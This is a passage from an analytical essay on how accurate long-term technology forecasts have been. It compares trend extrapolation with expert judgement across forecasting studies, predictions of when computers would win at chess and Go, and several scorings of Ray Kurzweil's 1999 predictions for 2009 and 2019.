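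It is also unclear how far Kahn and Wiener relied on trend extrapolation. They believed that long-term trends were easier to project than sequences of unique events, but a later study of forecasting methods, described below, classed their book as gaming and scenarios rather than trend analysis. Evidence that they had calculated dates from the falling cost of computing would make Albright's explanation much stronger.

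The computing items may have been easier to predict. Businesses already used computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use" required only that this use spread, while nobody had put a person into hibernation. This is compatible with Albright's explanation, because falling costs are a good reason to expect people to use more of something they already have, but a weaker reason to expect machines to learn to do something new.

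Vague wording may also have helped the computing forecasts, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. "Pervasive" has no threshold, and the item about cheap communication gives neither a price nor a capacity. Satellite broadcasting to homes, though, was a specific prediction, and the raters largely agreed about it. Some items outside computing were vague too, including the one the raters disagreed about most, on new techniques for keeping fit.

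The panel's expertise could have raised or lowered the ratings. A rater who knew communication well might have recognised more innovations that had arrived, or might have judged the forecasts more strictly. Separate scores from specialists in each field would help to settle this.

Chance is harder to rule out as an explanation. With one hundred items in nine fields, the average field had about 11, so suppose computers and communication had 11 items and nine were accurate. If all hundred items had been equally likely to prove accurate, a field of that size chosen in advance would have done at least this well about 1 percent of the time. But any of the nine fields could have stood out, and the chance that at least one would do this well is closer to 9 percent. The result would be more convincing if other forecasts showed the same pattern.

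### Mullins's larger sample

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) tested whether some forecasting methods are more accurate than others. Open Philanthropy commissioned the study from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology and chose the documents from which the forecasts were drawn. Researchers extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 of these documents and determined the outcomes of 435.

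A forecast succeeded if the event occurred within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall within it. An event that came much too early counted as a failure, so the results are not directly comparable with Albright's.

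| Method | Successes | Success rate | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 1 |

The table leaves out two methods with eight or fewer forecasts each. The gaming and scenarios row includes 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, of which 12 succeeded. Some of the 32 were about population and the labour force.

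Quantitative trend analysis did significantly better than scenarios and expert opinion, but its lead over models could easily be chance (p = 0.10). The results largely reflect differences between individual documents, which weakens their apparent support for extrapolators. All the expert opinion came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report. Half the successes of quantitative trend analysis came from NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which got 19 of 28 forecasts right. Without it, the method's success rate falls to about 37 percent, roughly the same as that of models.

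Forecasts within a single document also varied in difficulty. Another NASA report, *A Forecast of Space Technology*, predicted that the American space programme would return more data to Earth over the following decades than it had in 1974, which the researchers counted as a success. It also predicted that imaging devices on satellites would return at least 10 trillion bits a day in 2000, but this forecast failed. The second forecast was harder because it required the forecasters to know how steep the upward trend was.

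The statistical test does not support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would have succeeded 21 percent of the time. The test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for evidence against that assumption. Expert opinion passed with a success rate of 17 percent, after a few extreme errors were removed, because the sample was too small to show that it was worse than guessing. The success rate of quantitative trend analysis was comfortably above 21 percent.

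Forecasts of technology succeeded 37 percent of the time, close to the 41 percent for population and well above the 19 percent for the economy (17 of 91). These results don't separate computing from other technologies, so they can't show whether computing was easier to forecast. The success rate did not fall over longer forecast periods. It was 34 percent at ten years and 36 percent beyond twenty.

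### Military forecasts for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) does separate information from physical equipment. Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists and technologists rated the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and four to ten of them rated each one. A technology counted as available if any country had built and successfully tested a complete system, put one on sale or begun to use one, even experimentally.

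The average score was 0.76. It was 0.87 for the 38 forecasts about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command and control, and 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles. The difference was statistically significant whether or not half-true forecasts counted as correct, although the evidence was weaker when they didn't.

These forecasts, by other people about another period, show the same pattern that Albright found, so chance is a less likely explanation for his result. They give weaker support to his account of the cause, because the military list has the same imbalance in difficulty. One information forecast was that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield, while one physical forecast was that a combat vehicle would manoeuvre without touching the ground. Kott and Perconti suggest that the nature and maturity of the technologies may explain the gap, but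 say that the reasons are far from obvious.

The overall score of 0.76 probably overstates the forecasters' accuracy, because Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess and did not count technologies that arrived without anyone on the list having predicted them. They also give a figure of 89 percent, but it counts forecasts that pointed to a promising area of research even if the technology did not yet exist. They were harsh in one respect. They removed the forecasters' caveats, so a statement that something might be possible if research went well became a statement that it would exist.

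Neither study compares extrapolators with sceptics. Mullins's data contain no forecasts that something would fail to happen by a certain date. Kott and Perconti's list has a few, mostly from the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and some contradict other forecasts on the list. For example, the novel by the Army intelligence officer Ralph Peters put an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, but O'Hanlon predicted that neither ground nor air vehicles would have one. Kott and Perconti chose not to compare the forecasters' accuracy. They thought it would be unfair, partly because novelists mainly aim to entertain and partly because they had discarded O'Hanlon's long discussions of his own uncertainty.

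## Computer chess and Go

Albright, Mullins, and Kott and Perconti had few forecasts by sceptics to examine. There are more for chess and Go, where people on both sides made predictions that a match could test. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in May 1997. AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 in March 2016.

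Chess players also have numerical ratings, so a forecaster can plot the strength of the best programs and extend the line. In the Elo system, a player who leads an opponent by d points is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76 percent. A beginner is rated around 800 and a master 2,200. The highest human rating in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) is 2,882.

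A linear rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so a program that gains 50 points a year doubles its odds about every 2.4 years.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. They published the prediction in 1958. It took 40 years for a computer to beat the champion.

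Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their reasons: one program designed small electric motors, another played a fair game of checkers, several knew the rudiments of chess, and research was moving quickly. None of these is a measurement of progress over time. One of the first programs to play a complete game of chess dates from about 1957, so there was hardly any past rate of improvement to extrapolate. The roboticist Hans Moravec later put its rating at about 800, though AI Impacts could not find his source. Rising from 800 to 2,800 in ten years would have required gaining 200 points a year, about four times the rate programs later achieved.

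Simon and Newell appealed to the speed of research, which is a kind of extrapolation. But they had no number for that speed, so nobody could have checked it or used it to calculate a date. Their error is therefore evidence against optimism about AI, but not much evidence about how well fitting trends to data works.

Simon stood by his predictions. When the philosopher William Rapaport asked him for a reference, in emails published as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again for the same reasons, and added that some people never seem to learn. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that machines would master chess, but not of the date, which was 30 years too early.

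### Dreyfus, Levy and Hofstadter

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the prediction in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. With two years left, he wrote, no program could play even amateur chess. He argued that good players notice which part of the board matters and calculate only there, while a program that has to examine the alternatives has many times more of them to examine with every move it looks ahead.

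In 1967 the program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess, which delighted AI researchers. The loss did not refute him, because he had described the programs of 1965 and had not said that a computer could never play well. He also gave no date, so his scepticism cannot be scored as a forecast. He may have been right about how people play, but Deep Blue later beat the world champion without playing that way.

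In 1968 the AI pioneer John McCarthy told David Levy, a Scottish player who became an International Master (the rank below grandmaster), that a program would beat him within ten years. In *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy recalls offering to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half the bet, and two more researchers joined later. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in playing a formal match until 1977, because no program was good enough. In 1978 he beat CHESS 4.7, the strongest program of the day, by 3½ to 1½ (Chesspedia, *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*).

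Levy's later forecasts were more mixed. In 1973 he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. This was about right, since according to the Chessprogramming wiki, the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in December 1989, a little over a year after the extended deadline. But he also speculated that no program would earn the title of International Master before the end of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He reasoned that he had seen no conceptual progress in over two decades, but programs improved largely by using their existing methods on a larger scale.

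In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He gave no date, but the claim was testable, and Deep Blue refuted it by beating the world champion even though it could do nothing but play chess. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that the machine had 480 custom chess chips. Someone who accepted Hofstadter's view in 1979 would have predicted the champion's defeat much too late, or expected far too much of the machine that achieved it.

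### How faster hardware bought rating points

A chess program looks ahead by examining its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on. Each move by one side is a ply. Searching one ply deeper takes about six times as much computation, even when the program skips lines that cannot affect its choice.

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, measured how much extra search depth improved play. He had his chess machine Belle play against copies of itself that searched to different depths but were otherwise identical. Each extra ply added roughly 200 rating points, although the gain shrank at greater depths.

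These two figures imply that doubling a machine's speed adds 1/log₂ 6, or 0.39, of a ply, which is worth about 77 rating points. If speed doubles every 18 months, ratings should rise by about 52 points a year, and if it doubles every two years, by about 39. Ratings did rise at about these rates. L. Stephen Coles calculated in Dr. Dobb's in 1994 that the best programs had gained about 40 points a year since 1960. CITP Blog's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) gives a historical rate of about 50.

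The match is a little closer than it should be, because it leaves no room for better software. In an online discussion (Berliner and Hsu 1990), Hans Berliner reported that his machine Hitech's rating had risen from 2,150 to 2,413 since 1985 without any increase in hardware speed, or about 50 points a year from software alone. If faster hardware had added another 50, the best ratings should have risen about twice as fast as they did, so by then hardware was probably contributing less than Thompson's early figure implies. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a later comparison of old and new programs, attributes 30 to 50 percent of the gain in ratings to computing power and the rest to algorithms. A forecaster needed to know this split to predict ratings from computing power alone, but not to extend the rating trend.

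The designers of Deep Blue used the same relationship. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had started the project as a student, wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. The extra speed would have added 3.9 plies, or about 770 points at Thompson's rate, enough to lift a machine rated 2,200 well above Kasparov. In a conference talk, Hsu plotted ratings against search depth for Belle, Hitech and Deep Thought, and marked a target zone for Deep Blue. The trend in chess, like Moore's law, was therefore partly a target that engineers worked toward.

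### What a forecaster would have said in 1985

In November 1985, Los Angeles Times' *Computer Knows the Right Moves, Is Master at Game of Chess* reported that Hitech had a rating of about 2,250 and the best human was near 2,800. Belle had become the first machine to reach the rank of master, 2,200, in 1983. The best programs of 1980 were at about 2,000. Adding Moravec's 800 for 1957 gives four points, and the least-squares line through them is

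rating = 2,272 + 52.6 × (year − 1985).

The line reaches 2,800 in 1995, two years before Deep Blue's victory. It also gives dates for two lower levels, International Master and grandmaster, assuming ratings of about 2,400 and 2,500 respectively.

| Event | Rating needed | Date from the line | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program beats a grandmaster in a major tournament | 2,500 | 1989 | November 1988 |
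| Program beats Levy in a match | 2,400 | 1987 | December 1989 |
| Program beats the world champion in a match | 2,800 | 1995 | May 1997 |

On the trend line, the best program of 1978 has a rating of about 1,900, some 500 points below an International Master. Extrapolating the trend would therefore have supported Levy's side of his first bet, against the AI researchers.

Moravec's figure is the weakest of the four, and a forecaster in 1985 would not have had it. Leaving it out still gives 1995, but from only three points spanning five years. Raising Moravec's figure to 1,200, the top of the range that AI Impacts found for early programs, gives 2000. Starting from Hitech's rating and adding Coles's 40 points a year gives 1999. The ratings also come from different groups of players, which could easily shift the answer by a year or two. A careful forecaster would have predicted roughly 1995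 to 2000.

Whether the forecast succeeded also depends on what counts as beating the champion. Deep Blue's win in a six-game match does not prove that it was the stronger player. AI Impacts dates computers overtaking humans to 2006, when a program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list first had a higher rating than any human. By that standard the line was 11 years early. But the Swedish association tests programs on standard hardware, while the line was drawn through the ratings of Belle and Hitech, which, like Deep Blue, used hardware built for chess. The 1997 match is therefore the fairer test.

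People who forecast without extrapolating a trend made some predictions that were too pessimistic and others that were too optimistic. In January 1988, Kasparov was asked whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000 and answered "No way" (*Scientific American*, quoted in Malkamaki 2001). Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. In COMPUTE! (1990), Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted a computer champion within four years, three years too early.

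Ray Kurzweil did use the trend when he predicted in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that a computer would beat the champion by about the end of the decade. He later said he had noted that programs were gaining about 45 points a year while the best human rating barely moved, which gave a date of 1998, one year off. His forecast and the 1985 line rely on the same run of ratings, so they aren't two independent successes for trend extrapolation.

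That run was unusually smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found only one notable jump, in 2008, equal to about four years of ordinary progress. Ratings also have a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. CITP Blog cites research by the computer scientist Ken Regan that puts perfect play at around 3,600. A critic who said in 1985 that the trend must eventually flatten would have been right, but the human champion was 800 points below the ceiling, which left room for computers to overtake him first.

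### Go and the hundred-year estimate

After Deep Blue's victory, many sceptics moved on to Go. A Go player often has more than 200 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking one move further ahead takes much more computation. It is also hard to judge from the board who is winning. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told a reporter that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for the game and said a program would have to play smart, like a person.

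Fotland was right about the programs of the time. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, says that from about 2000 to 2006 faster processors did little for Go programs, while chess programs could use them to search deeper. Someone who applied the chess argument to Go in 2000 would have correctly predicted that computing power would keep doubling, but would have been wrong to expect Go programs to become much stronger as a result over those years.

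The link between computing power and playing strength returned in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. In this method, the program plays out many partly random games from the current position and spends more of its time on the moves that win most often. It needs no rule for judging an unfinished position, and more processors let it play more games. From 2009 to 2013, a leading program, Zen, improved by close to one rank a year on a Go server. A difference of one amateur rank corresponds to one handicap stone, a head start given to the weaker player.

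### Forecasts of a Go champion

In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and expected programs to overtake the best humans in four years. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written the day before the match with Lee, counts this forecast as one year off and as evidence that extrapolations beat gut feelings. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, thought programs would need perhaps ten more years. Brundage adds that experts disagreed. In early 2015 he asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, and who expected it to take five years at most.

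Other extrapolators did worse than Yamashita. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that programs had been gaining about one rank a year and might beat the champion in about a decade if this continued. The handicap games listed by Mueller (2015) point to a similar date. Programs beat professionals in 2008 with head starts of eight and seven stones and in 2009 with seven, and by 2015 they sometimes won with four but lost with three. A line through these wins falls by half a stone a year and reaches an even game in 2023. Correcting for the opponents' ranks moves that date up to about 2021.

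| Forecast | Basis | Date | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997 | Judgement | 2097 or later | At least 80 years late |
| Yamashita, 2011 | Trend | 2015 | 1 year early |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Trend | About 2024 | 8 years late |
| Coulom, 2014 | Judgement | About 2024 | 8 years late |
| Bowling, 2015 | Judgement | 2020 at the latest | Correct |
| Handicap line, 2015 | Trend | 2021 to 2023 | 5 to 7 years late |

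The best dated estimate came from a trend line, but so did two of the poor ones, and the extrapolators of 2014 and 2015 had more data than Yamashita. Brundage acknowledges that progress slowed after 2011 and that Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had redone the calculation. His forecast was close because the slowdown was followed by a jump, neither of which he had foreseen. Bowling's answer was an upper limit, which is easier to get right than a date. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers to date superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Using that date would make the late forecasts slightly more accurate and Yamashita's slightly less so.

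### What the new method did to the trend

The jump came from neural networks, programs that learn from examples, and from much more hardware. In December 2014, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* described a network that predicted expert players' moves 55 percent of the time. The network beat the program GNU Go in 97 percent of games without searching ahead. Yamashita, whose forecast had come closest to the right date, replied "Incredible!" on the programmers' mailing list.

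Thirteen months later, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Huang 2016) announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. AlphaGo combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. Brundage argues that hardware accounts for much of the apparent leap. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Its largest version used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while individuals or pairs wrote most of the earlier programs.

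On this account the trend line measured what a few programmers could do with modest machines, and it stopped applying when a large company took up the problem. The line could not be used to predict when that would happen. Brundage extrapolated more narrowly, from AlphaGo's ratings with different numbers of graphics chips. Extending that trend to the longer thinking time of the match with Lee gave a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee's level, without assuming any improvement in the software. He gave AlphaGo a very good chance, and it won. But he was forecasting one program's next match, when DeepMind was already confident, which is much easier than forecasting in 2011 the year a program would reach that level.

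Fotland was more accurate than Hut. AlphaGo's networks learned from a large collection of human games and picked out promising moves before the search began, which is close to what Fotland had said a program would need. He was wrong to dismiss search, since AlphaGo relied on it too. Hut's estimate of a hundred years depended on nobody finding such a method for generations, and he had no evidence about that.

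## Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who built a reading machine for the blind and commercial speech-recognition systems. He used computers' rising chess ratings to predict when one would win at chess. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he applied similar reasoning to medicine, schools, warfare and love, and described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He gave dates for so many predictions that several people have been able to score them, with results ranging from 7 to 94 percent correct.

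### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out the theory behind the predictions. People use the best tools they have to build better ones, so each generation of technology arrives sooner than the last. Kurzweil thinks this is true of every evolutionary process, including biological evolution.

Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he argues that when one technology nears its limit, another takes over and growth continues. By his count, the integrated circuit was the fifth technology to sustain the growth of computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

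Kurzweil also claims that the growth speeds up. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, his points curved upward instead of following a straight line. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He calls this double exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The curve he fitted is

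calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

It gives a doubling time of about 15 months in 1999, falling to less than 12 months in 2019.

Kurzweil derives this kind of growth from a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount spent on computing. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing power in use, N · V. If spending is constant, W grows exponentially. If spending grows at a rate r, then

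W(t) = W₀ · exp[(a/r)(e^(rt) − 1)],

where a is the initial growth rate of knowledge. This is a double exponential. The essay gives a different solution, in which the exponent grows only with t², but the mistake doesn't affect the curve he fitted to the data.

The model assumes that knowledge of how to build computers grows in proportion to computing power, which nobody can check because such knowledge has no unit. It also assumes that spending on computers keeps outgrowing the rest of the economy, which can't continue forever.

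### Objections to the law

The physicist Theodore Modis objected that Kurzweil's exponential was the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies follow S-curves, so they disagree about whether a successor will always arrive in time to continue the exponential. He argues that computing differs from a rabbit population, which runs out of food and space, because each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next. He expects physical limits to matter eventually, but not in this century.

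Kurzweil's evidence is four cases in which one technology replaced another. That is a small sample, and he chose the series already knowing that it had continued.

The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022, mainly objects to Kurzweil's claim of acceleration. He says that Kurzweil fitted a curve to a series of silicon chips plus one much older point from a different technology. The older point makes the curve bend, and the extrapolation continues that bend into the future. Luu also says that chipmakers around 2000 were briefly beating the industry's own schedule with methods that engineers did not expect to keep working. Undergraduate courses already taught that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the same gains in speed.

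The first complaint doesn't apply to the chart of 49 machines, because it has many early points, but the second does. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) answers such doubts by saying that the trend had held for 110 years, through two world wars and the Great Depression. This record is better evidence that growth will continue than that it will keep speeding up.

*Appendix L*, a critique of Kurzweil, disputes his broader claim that the pace of all progress doubles at ever shorter intervals, first fourteen years, then seven, and so on. It calculates that after fifteen doublings and about 27 years, the next would take roughly eight hours. This shows that the sequence is absurd, since its intervals never total more than 28 years, however many there are. But it does not refute the formula for computing, which gives a doubling time of about ten months in 2027.

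In a 2011 MIT Technology Review article, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves questioned whether computing power would lead to intelligence, as Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reported. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI also needs software. Developers would have to get it by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or creating an equivalent from scratch.

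Allen and Greaves thought scientists were unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045, because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage reprinted in *The Complexity Brake*, they write that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. Brain research could therefore slow even while computers improve exponentially.

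Kurzweil had already agreed in 2001 that hardware alone would not be sufficient for human-level intelligence. He argued that researchers could copy the brain's design using scanners, which were also improving exponentially, and later using tiny robots inside its blood vessels. Cannon adds in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that people can simulate a system they do not understand.

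Since then, most of the progress has come from building systems from scratch. The programs that now hold conversations and write software learned from huge amounts of text, without their developers first having to scan or understand a brain. Allen and Greaves may have been right about brain research, but it has mattered less than either side expected. Nobody can score their claim about human-level AI until 2045, or until someone builds it. Kurzweil expects human-level AI much sooner. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and he has a public bet on a similar claim.

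### How Kurzweil scored himself

In early 2010, the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of the predictions for 2009 were wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108. He judged 89 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct" (meaning that they would come true within a few years), three partly correct, two about ten years off, and one, which he described as tongue in cheek, wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) gives the total for the first two groups as 102 of 108, or 94.4 percent.

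In October 2010 Kurzweil published a longer review, which counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and three wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 percent, the figure his supporters usually quote. The 12 "essentially correct" predictions had not quite come true yet, and if they are not counted as correct, the figure is 78 percent.

Kurzweil's assessment of his predictions depends heavily on how he reads them. He predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and counts this as correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore small music players as pins. He also predicted that people would commonly use translation software to talk by phone across languages, and counts this as correct because translation apps for smartphones appeared in the second half of 2009. He defends a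 prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, but in the same passage he cites a forecast that one major type would reach 6 percent of the chip market by 2015.

John Rennie, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, complains that Kurzweil interprets his predictions freely unless the exact wording helps him. For example, Kurzweil defends his prediction of displays that project images into the eye by pointing out that he never said they would be common. Rennie also finds that Kurzweil paired many correct statements with doubtful ones. Kurzweil was right that portable computers would become much lighter and thinner, but he added that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked in a network.

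### Independent scores

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013), a co-author of *Sigmoids behaving badly*, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. There were nine assessors, though not all of them rated every statement. Of all their judgements, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. Giving each assessor equal weight made very little difference. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website called Youtopia, was harsher, with 30 percent of judgements true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false.

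Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was very bad at assessing himself. He considered even 30 percent accuracy much better than chance, but readers asked how he could know what chance would have produced. Some predictions were much easier to get right than others. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first statement false and the second true, so the pair counts as half right even though the correct statement predicted no change.

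Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements. 34 assessors made 3,078 judgements, and 24 of them rated every statement. The judgements were 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 50 percent false. The assessors were unanimous on five statements, all of which they judged false.

Luu points out that these are percentages of judgements, so they don't mean that 12 percent of the statements were true. When he averaged the ratings for each statement and rounded to the nearest grade, three of the 105 came out as true and 32 as false. This method can be harsh, since a statement that half the assessors call true and half call weakly false will never round to true. But it shows that the assessors agreed on very few clear successes.

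Luu's own score comes from a different list. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86 percent figure and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded the predictions in an archived copy of that list from the time, which were dated from 1985 to 2019. He excluded statements he found too vague or could not judge, and counted four of the remaining 59 as correct, or 7 percent. Including a few borderline cases raised the score to seven of 62, or 11 percent.

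He read every statement literally, so a prediction that joined two claims with "and" counted as true only if both were. For example, he rejected the prediction that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use in 2019, because only neural networks were. His list also covers only part of what Kurzweil predicted. His score is therefore a lower bound on how well Kurzweil did, and Kurzweil's own score is an upper bound.

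| Scoring | Statements | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108, for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147, for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine assessors | 172, for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 105, for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | 59, for 1985 to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

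In Armstrong's two exercises, the share of favourable judgements fell from 42 percent for predictions ten years ahead to 24 percent for those twenty years ahead. The comparison is rough because different people judged different statements. Still, a decline would be expected if Kurzweil assumed too high a growth rate, since the error would compound over time.

### Which kinds of prediction came true

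Armstrong reported totals for the whole list, without separate figures for computing, medicine or society. The table below groups some of the main predictions for 2019 by subject and shows whether each was true at the end of that year.

| Subject | Broadly true in 2019 | False in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Wireless internet access from almost anywhere | Carbon nanotubes replace silicon; nobody uses rotating hard disks |
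| Software and language | Much better machine translation; working speech recognition; wide use of neural networks | Speech and gestures replace keyboards; most business transactions involve a simulated person |
| Virtual reality | None of the main statements | Glasses and contact lenses project virtual worlds onto the retina; people use booths that simulate touch |
| Biology and medicine | Wide use of cochlear implants, which restore some hearing | Life expectancy exceeds 100 years |
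| Society | No global economic collapse; privacy is a major political issue | Computers do most of the driving; paper books are almost obsolete; household robots are everywhere |

The statements about software and language did best, and those about virtual reality did worst. The correct predictions about medicine and society were mostly safe ones. Luu notes, for example, that cochlear implant use had been rising slowly and steadily before Kurzweil wrote, and continued to do so.

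A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* reached a similar view in 2020, writing that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but was generally much better on software. The commenter also doubted that anyone could have predicted the advances in speech and translation by extrapolating from the methods of 1999. Researchers replaced those methods with neural networks that needed far more computing power. This supports Kurzweil's belief that more computing power would eventually produce better software, even when nobody could say how.

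The pattern may be less clear than it looks, because someone who already knows the outcomes can choose categories that separate the hits from the misses. Another commenter used statistics to look for groups of statements that assessors had treated alike in the 2019 judgements, and found no simple division, by subject or otherwise.

Kurzweil also applied the law outside computing, to life expectancy. He wrote in 2001 that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years the annual gain would be more than a year. Luu puts the actual gain at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up.

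### One hardware prediction in numbers

Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 a $4,000 computer, in 1999 dollars, would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. This was his estimate of the brain's capacity, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection.

Adjusted for inflation, $4,000 in 1999 was worth about $6,100 in 2019. Nvidia's Titan RTX graphics processor cost $2,500 that year. It could perform up to about 16 trillion calculations per second at standard precision, or 130 trillion at the lower precision that neural networks can use. Two would have cost $5,000, leaving about $1,100 for the rest of the computer.

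The pair fell short of Kurzweil's figure by a factor of about 600 (just over nine doublings) at standard precision and 77 (a little over six doublings) at low precision. The low-precision figure is probably fairer, because his projections from 2000 onward assume the simple calculations that neural networks use. Choosing a different processor could change either gap by about one doubling.

The last two rows of the table give simpler forecasts for comparison. Both start from about 5.7 billion calculations per second, the speed Kurzweil's fitted curve gives for a $4,000 computer in 1999.

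| Forecast for $4,000 in 2019 | Trillion calculations per second | Off by a factor of (standard precision) | Off by a factor of (low precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 1999 prediction | 20,000 | 600 | 77 |
| His 2001 formula | 2,200 | 67 | 8 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 59 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| No change | 0.0057 | 5,800 | 46,000 |

Kurzweil came far closer than a forecast of no progress would have, but a plain exponential with an 18-month doubling time would have come much closer still. Over the twenty years, computing power per dollar doubled every 15 to 19 months on average, depending on the numerical precision. The further acceleration he expected, which distinguishes his law from a plain exponential trend, did not occur.

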